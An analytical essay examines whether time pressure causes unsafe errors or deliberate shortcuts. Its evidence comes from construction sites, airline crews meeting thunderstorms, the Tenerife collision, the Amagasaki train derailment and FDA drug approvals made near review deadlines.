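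This supports the idea that pressure causes errors, but it has little bearing on violations, because the survey measured lapses and not deliberate shortcuts. Lee and colleagues asked about pressure and lapses in one questionnaire and about injuries in another a month later. The gap helps show that the lapses came before the injuries, but the results can't show whether pressure came before the lapses.

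Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh cite older work by Hinze, who found that projects ahead of schedule reported few injuries while those behind schedule reported more. The delays may not have caused the injuries, since difficult ground or bad management could cause both, and serious injuries themselves cause delays. *Production Control and Safety* argues that poor planning is a common source of rushing, fatigue, frustration and conflict between output and safety, and that better planning could make sites considerably safer without any change to the safety rules. If so, reducing time pressure alone would bring only some of the benefit of better planning.

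### The same person reporting pressure and conduct

Many surveys ask the same worker how much pressure there is and how safely he behaves. A tired or unhappy worker may answer both questions gloomily, and someone who has just had an accident may look back and remember having been in a hurry. The answers will then be correlated even if pressure had no effect on behaviour.

If pressure and unsafe conduct were unrelated, but a general tendency to complain accounted for 20% of the variation in people's answers about each, the answers would still have a correlation of 0.2. In a survey of 176 people, any correlation above about 0.15 is statistically significant, so the researchers would report a link that exists only in how people fill in questionnaires. Asking the same people again a month later doesn't remove the problem, because those who complained the first time will probably complain again.

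Survey questions about these pressures can be hard to tell apart. *Factors Influencing Safety on Construction Projects (fSCPs)* lists production pressure, work overload, fatigue, working pace, overtime and schedule delay as separate factors, but it describes overload as quite similar to production pressure. A worker who agrees that he is "often rushed" could mean almost any of them. It would help if one of the two measurements came from someone other than the worker. For example, researchers could take delays from the project schedule and have an observer on the ground count how many roofers are clipped on.

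### Accidents that nobody reports

Injury records avoid some of these problems, but pressure can distort them too. Lee and colleagues cite research linking high production pressure to more accidents and to more unreported accidents. Reporting takes time and may stop the job, so a crew that is already late has reasons not to do it. Failing to report is often itself a violation, much like the nurses' habit of signing for a drug at its scheduled time after giving it early.

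A site under pressure can look safer than a calm one if its workers report a smaller share of their injuries. Suppose a calm site has 20 injuries in a year and workers report 80% of them, while a hurried site has 30 and workers report half. The records will show 16 injuries at the calm site and 15 at the hurried one, even though the hurried site had 50% more injuries.

Questionnaires are therefore likely to overstate the effect of pressure, and company records to understate it. The two biases need not be equal, so averaging the results would not reliably correct for them. Deaths are a better measure because they are much harder to conceal than sprains or near misses, but they are too rare on most sites for a useful comparison.

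### The cooling tower at Willow Island

Fatal accidents get a thorough investigation, but it may not show whether hurry was to blame. Fifty-one workers died on 27 April 1978 while building a cooling tower at a power station at Willow Island, West Virginia. The top of the unfinished tower gave way and brought the scaffolding down with it.

The builders were raising the tower in rings of concrete called lifts, usually at about one a day. The scaffold and the equipment for hoisting more concrete hung from the concrete shell, with no scaffolding on the ground to support the work at the top. Each new lift therefore depended on the strength of the lifts the crew had placed over the previous few days.

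Engineers from the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the collapse for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They concluded that the most probable cause was putting construction loads on the shell before the concrete in lift 28 was strong enough to carry them. The crew had placed lift 28 the day before and was starting on lift 29.

This finding concerns load and strength, and does not attribute the decision to go ahead to the schedule. Later accounts often add that the contractors were rushing, which is plausible because waiting for concrete to harden delays the work and this concrete was only a day old. But a crew can load concrete too early without being behind schedule. If the routine is one lift a day and the weather turns cold enough to slow the hardening, the usual pace becomes dangerous.

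What the people in charge knew also matters. If they knew the concrete was too weak and carried on to save a day, the trade-off account fits. If they assumed a day was long enough because the earlier lifts had held, they made a mistake, and testing the concrete that morning might have stopped them.

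## Airline crews and a train driver running late

The investigators at Willow Island could estimate how strong the concrete was, but they couldn't determine what the people in charge had known or intended that morning. Airline flights are recorded more fully. Radar logs an aircraft's position every few seconds and airlines report its departure and arrival times, so researchers can compare what late and punctual crews did when they faced the same kind of danger.

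In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) compared how late crews and other crews responded to thunderstorms around Dallas. A crew that meets a storm can fly around it or go through it and risk turbulence, lightning and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that can force a low aircraft into the ground). Late crews went through more often, though it is less clear that they did so because they were late.

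### Airliners and thunderstorms near Dallas

Rhoda and Pawlak, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, wanted to help air traffic planners predict which routes pilots would accept in bad weather. They used 63 hours of radar data from nine stormy days in the spring and summer of 1997, when about 4,300 aircraft arrived to land at Dallas's two main airports. Of these, 1,279 met a storm at least once, for a total of 1,952 encounters. Aircraft flew through the storm in 1,310 encounters and around it in the other 642.

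A computer program identified the aircraft that flew through rain above a set intensity. Identifying those that had gone around a storm was harder to automate, because it depends on the route the pilot would otherwise have taken. An analyst therefore watched animated replays, judged which aircraft had turned aside, and drew a box around the storm that seemed to be the cause.

The most useful results concern heavy storms (level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rain intensity). Air traffic controllers assume, as a rule of thumb, that pilots will avoid such storms. Pilots are not bound by this assumption, so a crew that flew through a heavy storm took a risk but did not necessarily break a rule.

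| Encounters with heavy storms | Flew through |
|---|---|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| Farther from the airport | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Another aircraft had used the route in the last ten minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
| No aircraft had used the route in the last ten minutes | 79 of 298 (27%) |
| Late, more than 25 km from the airport | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Not late, more than 25 km from the airport | 31 of 175 (18%) |

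Distance from the airport made the largest difference. Rhoda and Pawlak point out that a crew close to the airport has less room to turn aside without losing its place in the landing queue, is busier, and sees more ground clutter on its own radar. Going around a storm near the airport also made the flight path much longer on average, while detours farther out added very little distance. Both the trade-off account and attention narrowing explain this pattern well, because the crews with the most to lose from a detour were also the busiest.

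Crews have more to do when they must make sharp turns before landing than when they fly straight to the runway. Near the airport, aircraft flew through heavy storms in 67 of 79 encounters on turning approaches (85%) and 14 of 16 on straight approaches (88%). The extra work does not seem to have made crews more likely to enter a storm, but a modest effect would be hard to see when nearly all aircraft flew through and one group had only 16 encounters.

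Following another aircraft mattered most near the airport, where more than 90% of followers flew through heavy storms, compared with 43% of crews with no aircraft just ahead. A safe passage by the aircraft in front is useful evidence about the weather, and pilots on the same radio frequency hear each other's reports. That evidence can also be misleading, because wind shear can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next, as Rhoda and Pawlak warn.

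### How much the late aircraft show

Across all distances, Rhoda and Pawlak report that late aircraft flew through heavy storms in 39 of 77 encounters (51%) and other aircraft in 79 of 531 (15%). These totals cannot be right. They add up to 608 encounters, of which 211 took place more than 25 km from the airport. That leaves 397 closer in, but the study recorded only 297 there. The totals also imply that the other aircraft flew through only 13% of heavy storms near the airport, when the figure for all aircraft there was 90%. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, and the 15% is probably much too low.

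The figures for storms farther out do not have this problem. Late aircraft flew through those storms 39% of the time, and other aircraft did so 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 38 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because a single aircraft or storm could account for several encounters. This is reasonable evidence that late aircraft entered storms more often, but how much more often is very uncertain.

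Rhoda and Pawlak also defined "late" in an unusual way. They counted an aircraft as late if it had been flying for 15 minutes longer than scheduled when it came within 60 nautical miles of the airport. A flight that left the gate an hour late and then flew at normal speed counted as on time, even though its crew may have been in a great hurry.

Aircraft often spend extra time in the air because controllers make them circle or send them around bad weather. The late group therefore probably included many crews who arrived when storms were widespread and hard to avoid. They had also burned more fuel than planned. A crew that is low on fuel has less freedom to wait or go elsewhere, and might choose the direct route even if it was not worried about the timetable.

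The trade-off account doesn't fit the result neatly, because detours far from the airport added little distance on average, so a late crew usually had little time to gain by flying through a storm. Crews may have overestimated the time a detour would add, or they may have already made several and been reluctant to make another. Storms with no short way around could also explain the difference, even if the crews' attitude to risk didn't change.

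A better comparison would match flights delayed at the gate for a reason unrelated to the weather, such as a faulty door, with punctual flights that met the same storm a few minutes earlier or later. Fuel and weather would then be less obvious alternative explanations for any difference between the two groups.

Rhoda and Pawlak also compared airlines and found no significant difference in how often their aircraft entered heavy storms. This doesn't rule out the possibility that crews take more risks when their airline presses them harder to arrive on time. The airlines could all have applied similar pressure, and the comparison required only about 20 encounters for each, so it would have detected only large differences.

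A later study of Chicago found less sign that delays matter. *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors* (Lin and Balakrishnan, 2013) examined arrivals at O'Hare airport on eight stormy days in 2008. Lin and Balakrishnan used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which flights would enter severe weather. They scored each variable's importance by scrambling its values and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The amount of severe weather within 50 km of the airport scored 22.7, and the number of aircraft that had recently taken the same path scored 10.6. Three measures of delay scored 5.5, 5.4 and 3.9. They concluded that the weather matters most and that the circumstances of the flight are secondary.

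The two studies covered different sets of flights, so their findings could both be right. The Dallas comparison included only aircraft that had met a storm, while the Chicago model covered all arrivals, and only about 66 of the roughly 4,400 flights in a typical test entered severe weather. Because a flight can enter a storm only where there is one, storm location was bound to be the strongest predictor. Splitting delay into three overlapping measures probably also lowered the score of each. Still, if lateness had a very large effect on crews, it should have ranked higher.

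### Hurrying before take-off

In *'Hurry-up' Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents*, McElhatton and Drew (1993) used pilots' own accounts to study what led crews to act as they did, which radar data doesn't show. The accounts came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others about things that went wrong. McElhatton and Drew searched it for words such as "hurry", "rush" and "late", which appeared in 1,142 detailed reports, about 3% of the total. From these, they selected 125 about airline and commuter flights with at least two pilots.

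In 63% of the reports, the crew made the hurried error while preparing the aircraft at the gate, and in another 27% while taxiing out. The consequences often appeared later, with a third of the incidents coming to light during take-off and 22% while taxiing out. A crew that loaded too little fuel or misread its route could reach the runway before anyone noticed.

McElhatton and Drew attribute this partly to the order of the work. During take-off, each step leads to the next: the crew applies power, checks the engines, then checks the speed. Before the flight, pilots may have to handle fuel, weather, paperwork, last-minute repairs and de-icing all at once, often in different places, and none of these tasks is a cue for another. Taxiing does have a set order, but McElhatton and Drew suggest that some crews are still finishing their pre-flight tasks when they leave the gate.

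They classed 60% of the errors as wrong actions, in which a pilot did a task incorrectly or did an unnecessary one, and 38% as omissions. The published count of omissions is 24 of 128, or only 19%, but 38% is probably correct because the two categories then cover nearly all the errors. Even at 38%, hurried pilots more often did a task incorrectly or unnecessarily than left one out.

Reports could name several sources of pressure. High workload appeared in 80% of them and delays in 55%. Gate agents or ground crew had pressed the pilots in 25%, and supervisors in only one report. An airline can still put pressure on its pilots through a tight schedule, without any manager telling a captain to hurry. Gate agents who hurried captains were often in a hurry themselves, and McElhatton and Drew suggest that publishing airlines' punctuality figures put pressure on both ground staff and pilots.

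Distraction played a part in 47% of the reports, which gives some support to the idea that hurry harms attention. In almost half of the incidents, crews deviated from federal regulations or a controller's clearance, and in a fifth they deviated from company procedure. McElhatton and Drew did not record whether the pilots knew they were breaking a rule. Some crews "delayed or ignored" a checklist, which could describe either a lapse or a decision.

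Pilots also had a reason to say they forgot a check they had skipped on purpose, or not to report it at all. American regulators generally waive the penalty for a breach that a pilot promptly reports to NASA, but only if it was inadvertent. This encourages pilots to report their mistakes.

Like accident reports, these reports leave out the hurried flights that went well, so they cannot show how much hurry raises the risk. About 3% of the detailed reports contained a word implying time pressure. If crews hurried on 1% of flights, that would suggest that hurry made a reportable incident about three times as likely. If they hurried on 3%, it would suggest no effect, and if they hurried on 30%, hurried flights would look safer than the rest. The study does not show which of these figures is right. It also cannot show that hurrying at the gate is more dangerous than hurrying in the air, because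 pilots may do most of their hurrying at the gate.

McElhatton and Drew's advice is mainly about preventing lapses. They recommend that crews restart an interrupted procedure from the beginning, and that pilots leave paperwork for a quieter part of the flight. NASA ASRS's *Hurry-Up in the Cockpit* (2007) likewise recommends strict use of checklists.

### Keeping to the plan when conditions change

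Some crews keep to a plan that was sensible at first, even after conditions have changed and call for another. The NASA psychologists Judith Orasanu and Key Dismukes, with various colleagues, studied this pattern, called plan continuation, in airline accidents. For example, a crew may carry on with a landing after the weather has worsened or when the aircraft is coming in too fast. The signs of danger often build up gradually, and no single sign may be clear enough to make the crew reconsider.

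The term describes what a crew did without explaining why. According to the trade-off account, a crew has more to lose by changing the plan the closer it is to finishing, so going on can look worthwhile even as the danger rises. A busy crew may also fail to notice that conditions have changed, or be so committed to landing that the alternatives no longer come to mind. All of this can happen without a deadline, but a deadline gives the crew even more to lose by changing the plan. Hindsight also lets investigators pick out the one sign that mattered from many that turned out to mean nothing.

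The collision at Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people, is the best-known example. A Boeing 747 operated by the Dutch airline KLM began its take-off in fog while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing on the same runway. McElhatton and Drew summarise an 18-month inquiry by the Air Line Pilots Association, an American union, which found that the KLM crew were worried about getting back to Amsterdam that evening without exceeding the legal limit on their duty time. The weather was also getting worse, and the cockpit recorder picked up the captain saying, "Hurry, or else it will close again completely."

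The captain therefore had two deadlines, one legal and one set by the fog, and nobody can say how much each affected him. The legal limit existed to keep tired crews from flying, so a safety rule was one source of the time pressure. But the captain was not rushing at every point that afternoon. The KLM crew had decided to refuel before leaving, which held up the Pan American aircraft behind them for more than an hour.

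Investigators faulted the captain for not following approved procedures and not abandoning the take-off, but they also cited misunderstood instructions. He had permission for his route after take-off but not for the take-off itself. Starting was an error if he thought he had both, perhaps because he heard what he was hoping to hear, and a violation if he knew he didn't. He is very unlikely to have known that another aircraft was in his way, so he probably did not weigh that danger against the delay. At most, he accepted what looked like a small risk in starting without explicit permission.

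### The derailment at Amagasaki

On the morning of 25 April 2005, a West Japan Railway (JR West) commuter train that was running a little over a minute late derailed on a curve at Amagasaki, in western Japan, and hit an apartment building. The 23-year-old driver, Ryujiro Takami, and 106 passengers died, and 562 people were injured.

This account follows the Japan Transport Safety Board's *福知山線列車脱線事故に係る鉄道事故調査報告書の概要*, a summary of the official investigation. About 25 minutes before the derailment, Takami drove an empty train into Takarazuka station too fast. The automatic train stop, a safety system that can apply the brakes by itself, brought the train to an emergency stop. Company rules required him to call the control centre and wait for instructions before resetting the system. He reset it without calling and drove on.

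He then left Takarazuka with passengers. At Itami station, he braked late and stopped about 72 metres past the correct position. The investigators thought he might still have been worrying about what he had done at Takarazuka.

After leaving Itami, Takami telephoned the conductor at the back of the train and asked him to knock a bit off. The conductor took this as a request to report a shorter overrun, and answered that the train had gone quite a long way past. He hung up when a passenger rapped on the glass to ask why nobody had announced an apology. The conductor then radioed the control centre to report the overrun.

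While they were talking, the train passed Tsukaguchi station about 1 minute 12 seconds late. It then passed the point where Takami should have begun to brake and entered a curve with a limit of 70 km/h at about 116 km/h. The first car tipped over to the left, and the next four cars derailed.

### Whether the driver was making up time

In the popular account, Takami was speeding to get back on schedule. The Japan Times' *JR, train driver faulted in final report on crash* (2007) gives some support for this, reporting that he drove at 124–125 km/h to make up for the delay, on a stretch where the maximum was 120. It also reports that he was about 80 seconds late at Itami. If he was 72 seconds late at Tsukaguchi, he may have regained a few seconds between the two stations, though the 80-second figure is approximate.

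However, he may not have known he was above the limit. The investigators tested speedometers of the type in his train and calculated that, at around 120 km/h, these speedometers could show about 4 km/h less than the true speed. His display could therefore have read about 120 or 121. He was probably driving as fast as he thought the rules allowed, which a late driver might well do without meaning to break them.

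It is also hard to believe that he chose to take the curve at 116 km/h to save time. Driving at that speed instead of 70 km/h saves about two seconds every 100 metres (3.1 seconds instead of 5.1). To recover 72 seconds this way, he would have needed about 3.5 km of curve, and even a full circle with the same 304-metre radius is only 1.9 km around. Not slowing down beforehand would have saved a few more seconds, but he would have had to accept a very large risk to his own life.

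The Japan Transport Safety Board summary instead attributes the derailment to Takami braking late because he was distracted. He was listening closely to the conductor's radio call, since he believed the conductor had hung up on him when he asked for a false report. He was also thinking of excuses because he feared the retraining that JR West gave to drivers who made mistakes.

The driver's braking on the curve fits distraction better than deliberate speeding. Railway Gazette, reporting on the investigators' interim findings, says that he applied the normal brakes after entering the curve but, to their surprise, not the emergency brake. A driver who had decided to take the curve fast would have had little reason to brake at that point, while one who had been distracted by worry and had just noticed the curve would. It is less clear why he didn't use the emergency brake. He may not have realised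 how fast he was going, or he may have wanted to avoid another emergency stop that he would have to explain.

The investigators could not ask Takami what he was thinking, so they inferred it from the timing of the radio call and what he had said to the conductor. They express less certainty about causes further back, treating the late braking as nearly certain, the distraction as likely, and the influence of the company's treatment of drivers as possible. Newspaper summaries tend to leave out these differences in certainty. For example, the Japan Times' *A corporate culture turned fatal* (2007) says the report blamed the company's culture for the accident.

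Another reason to be careful with the report is that, according to The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West*, a member of the investigating commission gave a draft to JR West's president before publication and asked for the removal of a passage saying that the accident could have been avoided. But the leak is not a good reason to doubt the findings about Takami's fear of retraining, because someone trying to protect JR West would have had no reason to exaggerate the harm its retraining did.

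### What the fear of retraining did

JR West called the retraining *nikkin kyōiku*, or day-shift education. Drivers who failed to report an incident, or reported it falsely, could expect harsher retraining or discipline. The investigators found that some drivers, including Takami, saw the retraining as a penalty that did nothing to improve their driving. They recommended that the company stop relying on lectures about attitude and teach practical ways to prevent accidents.

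A penalty like this can affect a driver's calculations, since a penalty for lateness makes a shortcut more worthwhile in the trade-off formula. But Takami's penalty was mainly for the overrun, which he could not undo by going faster. He could still try to reduce the penalty by having the conductor report a shorter distance. This deliberate attempt to get around a rule fits the trade-off account well. His failure to call the control centre from Takarazuka may fit it too, since a call would have taken time and drawn attention to his mistake.

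The harsher penalty for concealment could deter drivers only if they thought the company was likely enough to find out. If concealment doubles the penalty, a driver who cares only about the penalty does better to hide an incident when the chance of discovery is below one half. If it triples the penalty, the threshold is one third. Other JR West drivers seem to have judged the risk acceptable. The investigators found that drivers had failed to report similar incidents before, partly because they feared retraining or discipline.

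The same penalty can also distract a driver without affecting any decision about how to drive. Takami knew the limit on the curve and probably didn't want to exceed it, but he may have been thinking up excuses and missed the place where he had to brake. That would make the speeding an error rather than a violation. This resembles attention narrowing, except that his attention would have been on the conversation about his last mistake rather than on driving. Goal shielding could also describe it, if avoiding the penalty had become his main goal, but nothing in the record shows which description fits.

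At Amagasaki, Takami's decision to hide the overrun seems to have led to his distraction. He had asked the conductor for a false report, but the line went dead and he didn't know what the conductor would say. He needed to hear it because his own account would have to match. If he had not tried to hide the overrun, he would have had less reason to follow the radio call so closely when he should have been watching the track, though he might still have been worrying about the retraining.

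The difference matters when deciding how severe a penalty should be. A heavier penalty for speeding would deter a driver who was thinking of speeding to save time. But it could add to the worry of a driver who already faced a penalty for one mistake, and make another mistake more likely. A company that knows only the train's speed cannot tell whether the driver was hurrying or distracted, and might respond to distraction by increasing the penalty.

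On the official account, the threat of retraining put more pressure on Takami than the delay did. The investigators found that the timetable had almost no slack and that the scheduled stop at Kawanishi-Ikeda was about five seconds too short. A looser timetable might have kept the train on time and spared him some pressure, but he would still have gone 72 metres past the platform mark at Itami and had to answer for it. The Japan Times' *Driving a train under pressure* (2007) also describes the heavy pressure that the company's operations and management had put on him.

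### Changes after the derailment

Automatic braking could have slowed the train regardless of what Takami was thinking about. JR West already had equipment on 94 curves that prevented trains from taking them too fast, but it had been slow to decide to install it on this line, where it was not yet in use. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board summary, the company should have given this curve priority. The overturning speed there, calculated with a simple formula, was 104 km/h, below the 120 km/h allowed on the approach. The government had not required such equipment, probably because two earlier derailments on curves had involved freight trains and hurt nobody.

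The investigators made their first recommendations to the transport minister in September 2005. They asked for automatic protection against speeding on curves, more accurate speedometers, and devices to record how drivers handled their trains. In June 2007, they added that railways should encourage staff to report incidents by setting up systems that don't punish them for it. They also wanted railways to limit radio calls with the driver of a moving train to those needed for safety, and to ban drivers from taking notes from the radio while driving.

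JR West reopened the line in June 2005 with automatic speed control on curves, and added slack to its timetable in 2006. In 2016, it stopped disciplining staff for unintentional errors. Extra slack helps a driver who is tempted to hurry, and ending punishment helps one who is tempted to hide a mistake or can't stop thinking about it. Automatic speed control protects passengers in all these cases, so a fall in speeding on curves would not show which explanation of Takami's behaviour was right.

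As with injuries on building sites, recorded overruns could rise even as the trains become safer, because drivers who no longer fear retraining should report more of them. Automatic recorders in the cab avoid this problem because they log overruns whether or not the driver reports them.

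## Drug approvals close to a legal deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who decide whether a new drug can go on sale, have deadlines. Unlike the driver at Amagasaki, who had seconds to act and whose own life was at risk, they spend months on each application and face no physical danger if they get it wrong. If the drugs they approve just before a deadline cause more trouble later than other drugs do, neither physical haste nor fear for their lives can be the reason.

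### What the FDA stood to lose

For at least two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA could spend on staff, in return for faster decisions. The FDA has six months from submission to decide on "priority" drugs, which address an unmet need or improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs, it had 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. It has to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten.

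KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) reports that no law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, and that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. But missing too many deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012). They add that the FDA had far less reason to hurry a drug that was already late, because that drug could no longer count towards the annual target. In the trade-off formula, the gain from finishing quickly is therefore largest just before the deadline and mostly disappears just after it.

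Approving a drug in the last week before the deadline breaks no rule. The FDA has to judge when it knows enough, and reviewers who stop asking questions slightly early are taking a risk that the rules allow. Skipping an optional consultation with outside experts is a shortcut but not a violation. The deadline doesn't force reviewers to approve a drug they have doubts about, because they can also meet it by refusing the drug. Refusal hands the work back to the company and, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, is much less risky for the agency's reputation.

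### Approvals that moved with the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the hazard of approval, meaning the chance that the FDA approves a drug that month if it hasn't already.

For standard drugs under the 12-month deadline, the hazard ratio was 11.7 in the twelfth month and 1.5 in the fourteenth. When the deadline moved to ten months, the ratio for the tenth month rose from 0.4 to 7.8. Changes in the drugs are unlikely to explain this shift, so it is good evidence that the deadline affected when the FDA decided. The drop after the new deadline was less clear, and the ratio was still 6.4 in the thirteenth month.

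For priority drugs in their sixth month of review, Carpenter and colleagues give a ratio of 17.5 after the Act and 0.057 before it. These seem to be the same comparison inverted, because the ratios for the two periods multiply to almost exactly 1 in each of the first 12 months, but Carpenter and colleagues treat the low figure as a separate finding about the earlier period. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was probably about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as a similar drug before the Act. The ratio for the seventh month was 11, so the FDA also approved many drugs slightly late.

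### The 2008 study and its correction

In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. The drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to receive a boxed warning (the FDA's most serious label warning), to leave the market for safety reasons, or to have one of their dosage forms discontinued.

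The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

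In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. This narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold, and Carpenter stood by his conclusion.

Those percentages imply 13 drugs with serious problems in the first group and 11 or 12 in the second. Using 11 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4 (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 7.9). The difference would no longer have been statistically significant if four of the 13 had not received a warning or been withdrawn, which is a small margin when four or five missing warnings are in dispute.

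Throckmorton's objection also suggests that the two sides classified drugs differently, since only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data were approved near a deadline. They may have used different deadlines for drugs that the FDA refused at first and approved after a second application.

### The 2012 follow-up

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. The intervals in the table are based on their published standard errors.

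| Later event | Near the deadline compared with other times | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning (odds ratio) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal (odds ratio) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued dosage form (odds ratio) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Number of safety alerts (ratio; 247 drugs) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The interval for withdrawals is wide because withdrawals are rare. The result for dosage forms is the weakest, and companies often drop a form of a drug because it sells badly. Together, the results suggest that drugs approved near the deadline have more safety problems, but they provide little information about how many more.

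### Whether difficult drugs reach the deadline more often

Reviewers may take longer over drugs with worrying data. Those drugs would then tend to be approved close to the deadline, and would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried.

An example with invented risks shows how strong this selection would have to be. Suppose easy drugs have a 3% chance of a serious problem and difficult ones a 20% chance, regardless of when the FDA approves them. If 10% of the drugs approved at other times were difficult, about 5% of that group would have problems, as in the corrected figures. For 15% of the near-deadline group to have problems without any effect of haste, about 70% of its drugs would have to be difficult. Selection that strong seems unlikely, but weaker selection could still account for part of the gap.

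Drugs approved after the deadline offer some evidence against selection. If difficulty alone explained the problems, the drugs that took longest to approve should have had the most. Carpenter's comparison group included these drugs, yet its rate of problems was lower than that of drugs approved just before the deadline. However, the group also included drugs approved early with little difficulty, and some late drugs may have been safer because a refusal had given the company time to fix what was wrong. Comparing drugs approved in the month before the deadline with those approved in the month after would be more useful, although the FDA still chooses which drugs miss the deadline.

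Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treats, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of submission. They also matched drugs on similar characteristics. Neither method removes differences that only the reviewers could see, such as an ambiguous trial result, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bias from such differences.

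They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the Act, when there was no deadline. Difficult drugs existed then too, but reviews averaged 33 months in 1991, so a drug approved in 11 or 12 months was probably unusually easy to review. The comparison may therefore overstate the effect of haste on the later drugs.

### Later attempts to find the link

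In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded that the 2012 paper omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already disputed the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

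Two further studies did not settle the matter. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had a safety withdrawal and 30 a new boxed warning. The time between approval and the deadline did not predict either outcome. If about 28% of these drugs were approved near their deadline, as in Carpenter's data, a rough calculation suggests that the study would probably have detected an effect on boxed warnings as large as the 2012 estimate, but would have missed a doubling of the odds more than half the time.

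Downing and colleagues reported a smaller effect in *JAMA*, also in 2017. They examined 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, as one would expect if easy cases finish early. This supports the selection argument in general, although the link with the deadline remained after adjustment. Fricker reports for the cancer news site ecancer that Downing and colleagues called for further research on near-deadline approval.

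Priority drugs complicate all these comparisons. In the FDA database, they were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning. They have the shortest deadline, but they also treat more serious conditions, for which "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable", according to the FDA researchers, quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. Their higher rate of warnings is therefore poor evidence that a six-month deadline is too short.

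Comparing all drugs approved before and after 1992 gives a result that doesn't depend on which drugs reach the deadline. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006) made this comparison in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* and found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. But if haste raised the rate of serious problems from 5% to 15% among the 28% of drugs approved near a deadline, the overall rate would rise only to about 8%, which would be easy to miss. The fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have made other approvals safer.

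A modest link between near-deadline approval and later safety problems seems more likely than no link or the sevenfold link for withdrawals. It is still unclear how much of the link comes from haste.

### What a rushed review could leave out

In a 2003 survey by the government's Office of Inspector General, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and consult outside advisers. They worried most about the end of the review, when the agency settles the wording of the label. A rushed label could lead to a boxed warning later even if the agency was right to approve the drug.

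Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once deadlines existed. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved near the deadline also seemed less likely to have had a committee review, but this difference was significant in only one of two models. The pattern would fit the trade-off account, since a missed deadline is visible at once while harm from a drug may take years to appear. However, it doesn't show whether reviewers knowingly gave up useful advice or thought they didn't need it. If they skipped committees mainly for straightforward drugs, this would have done little harm.

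### Approvals before the holidays

Drug approvals also surge before deadlines that have no legal force. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found surges in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, with no explicit quota or incentive to explain them. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. The American Economic Association, which published the paper, gives the American figure as 15.07% and describes the behaviour as "desk-clearing".

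Cohen and colleagues measured safety by adverse effects in patients, including hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, instead of by the regulator's warnings. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports twice as many for end-of-year approvals as for others. Such counts can mislead, because a drug taken by twice as many patients will produce about twice as many reports even if it is equally safe.

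Comparing approvals by month partly addresses the problem of difficult drugs, since a hard case has no obvious reason to finish in December instead of January. But reviewers trying to finish their work before the end of the year may leave the hardest decisions until last. Cohen and colleagues also found that the excess of adverse effects was greatest among the drugs approved fastest. Difficult drugs should take longer, so this favours haste as the explanation, unless many of the fast drugs were priority drugs, for which the FDA knowingly accepts more risk.

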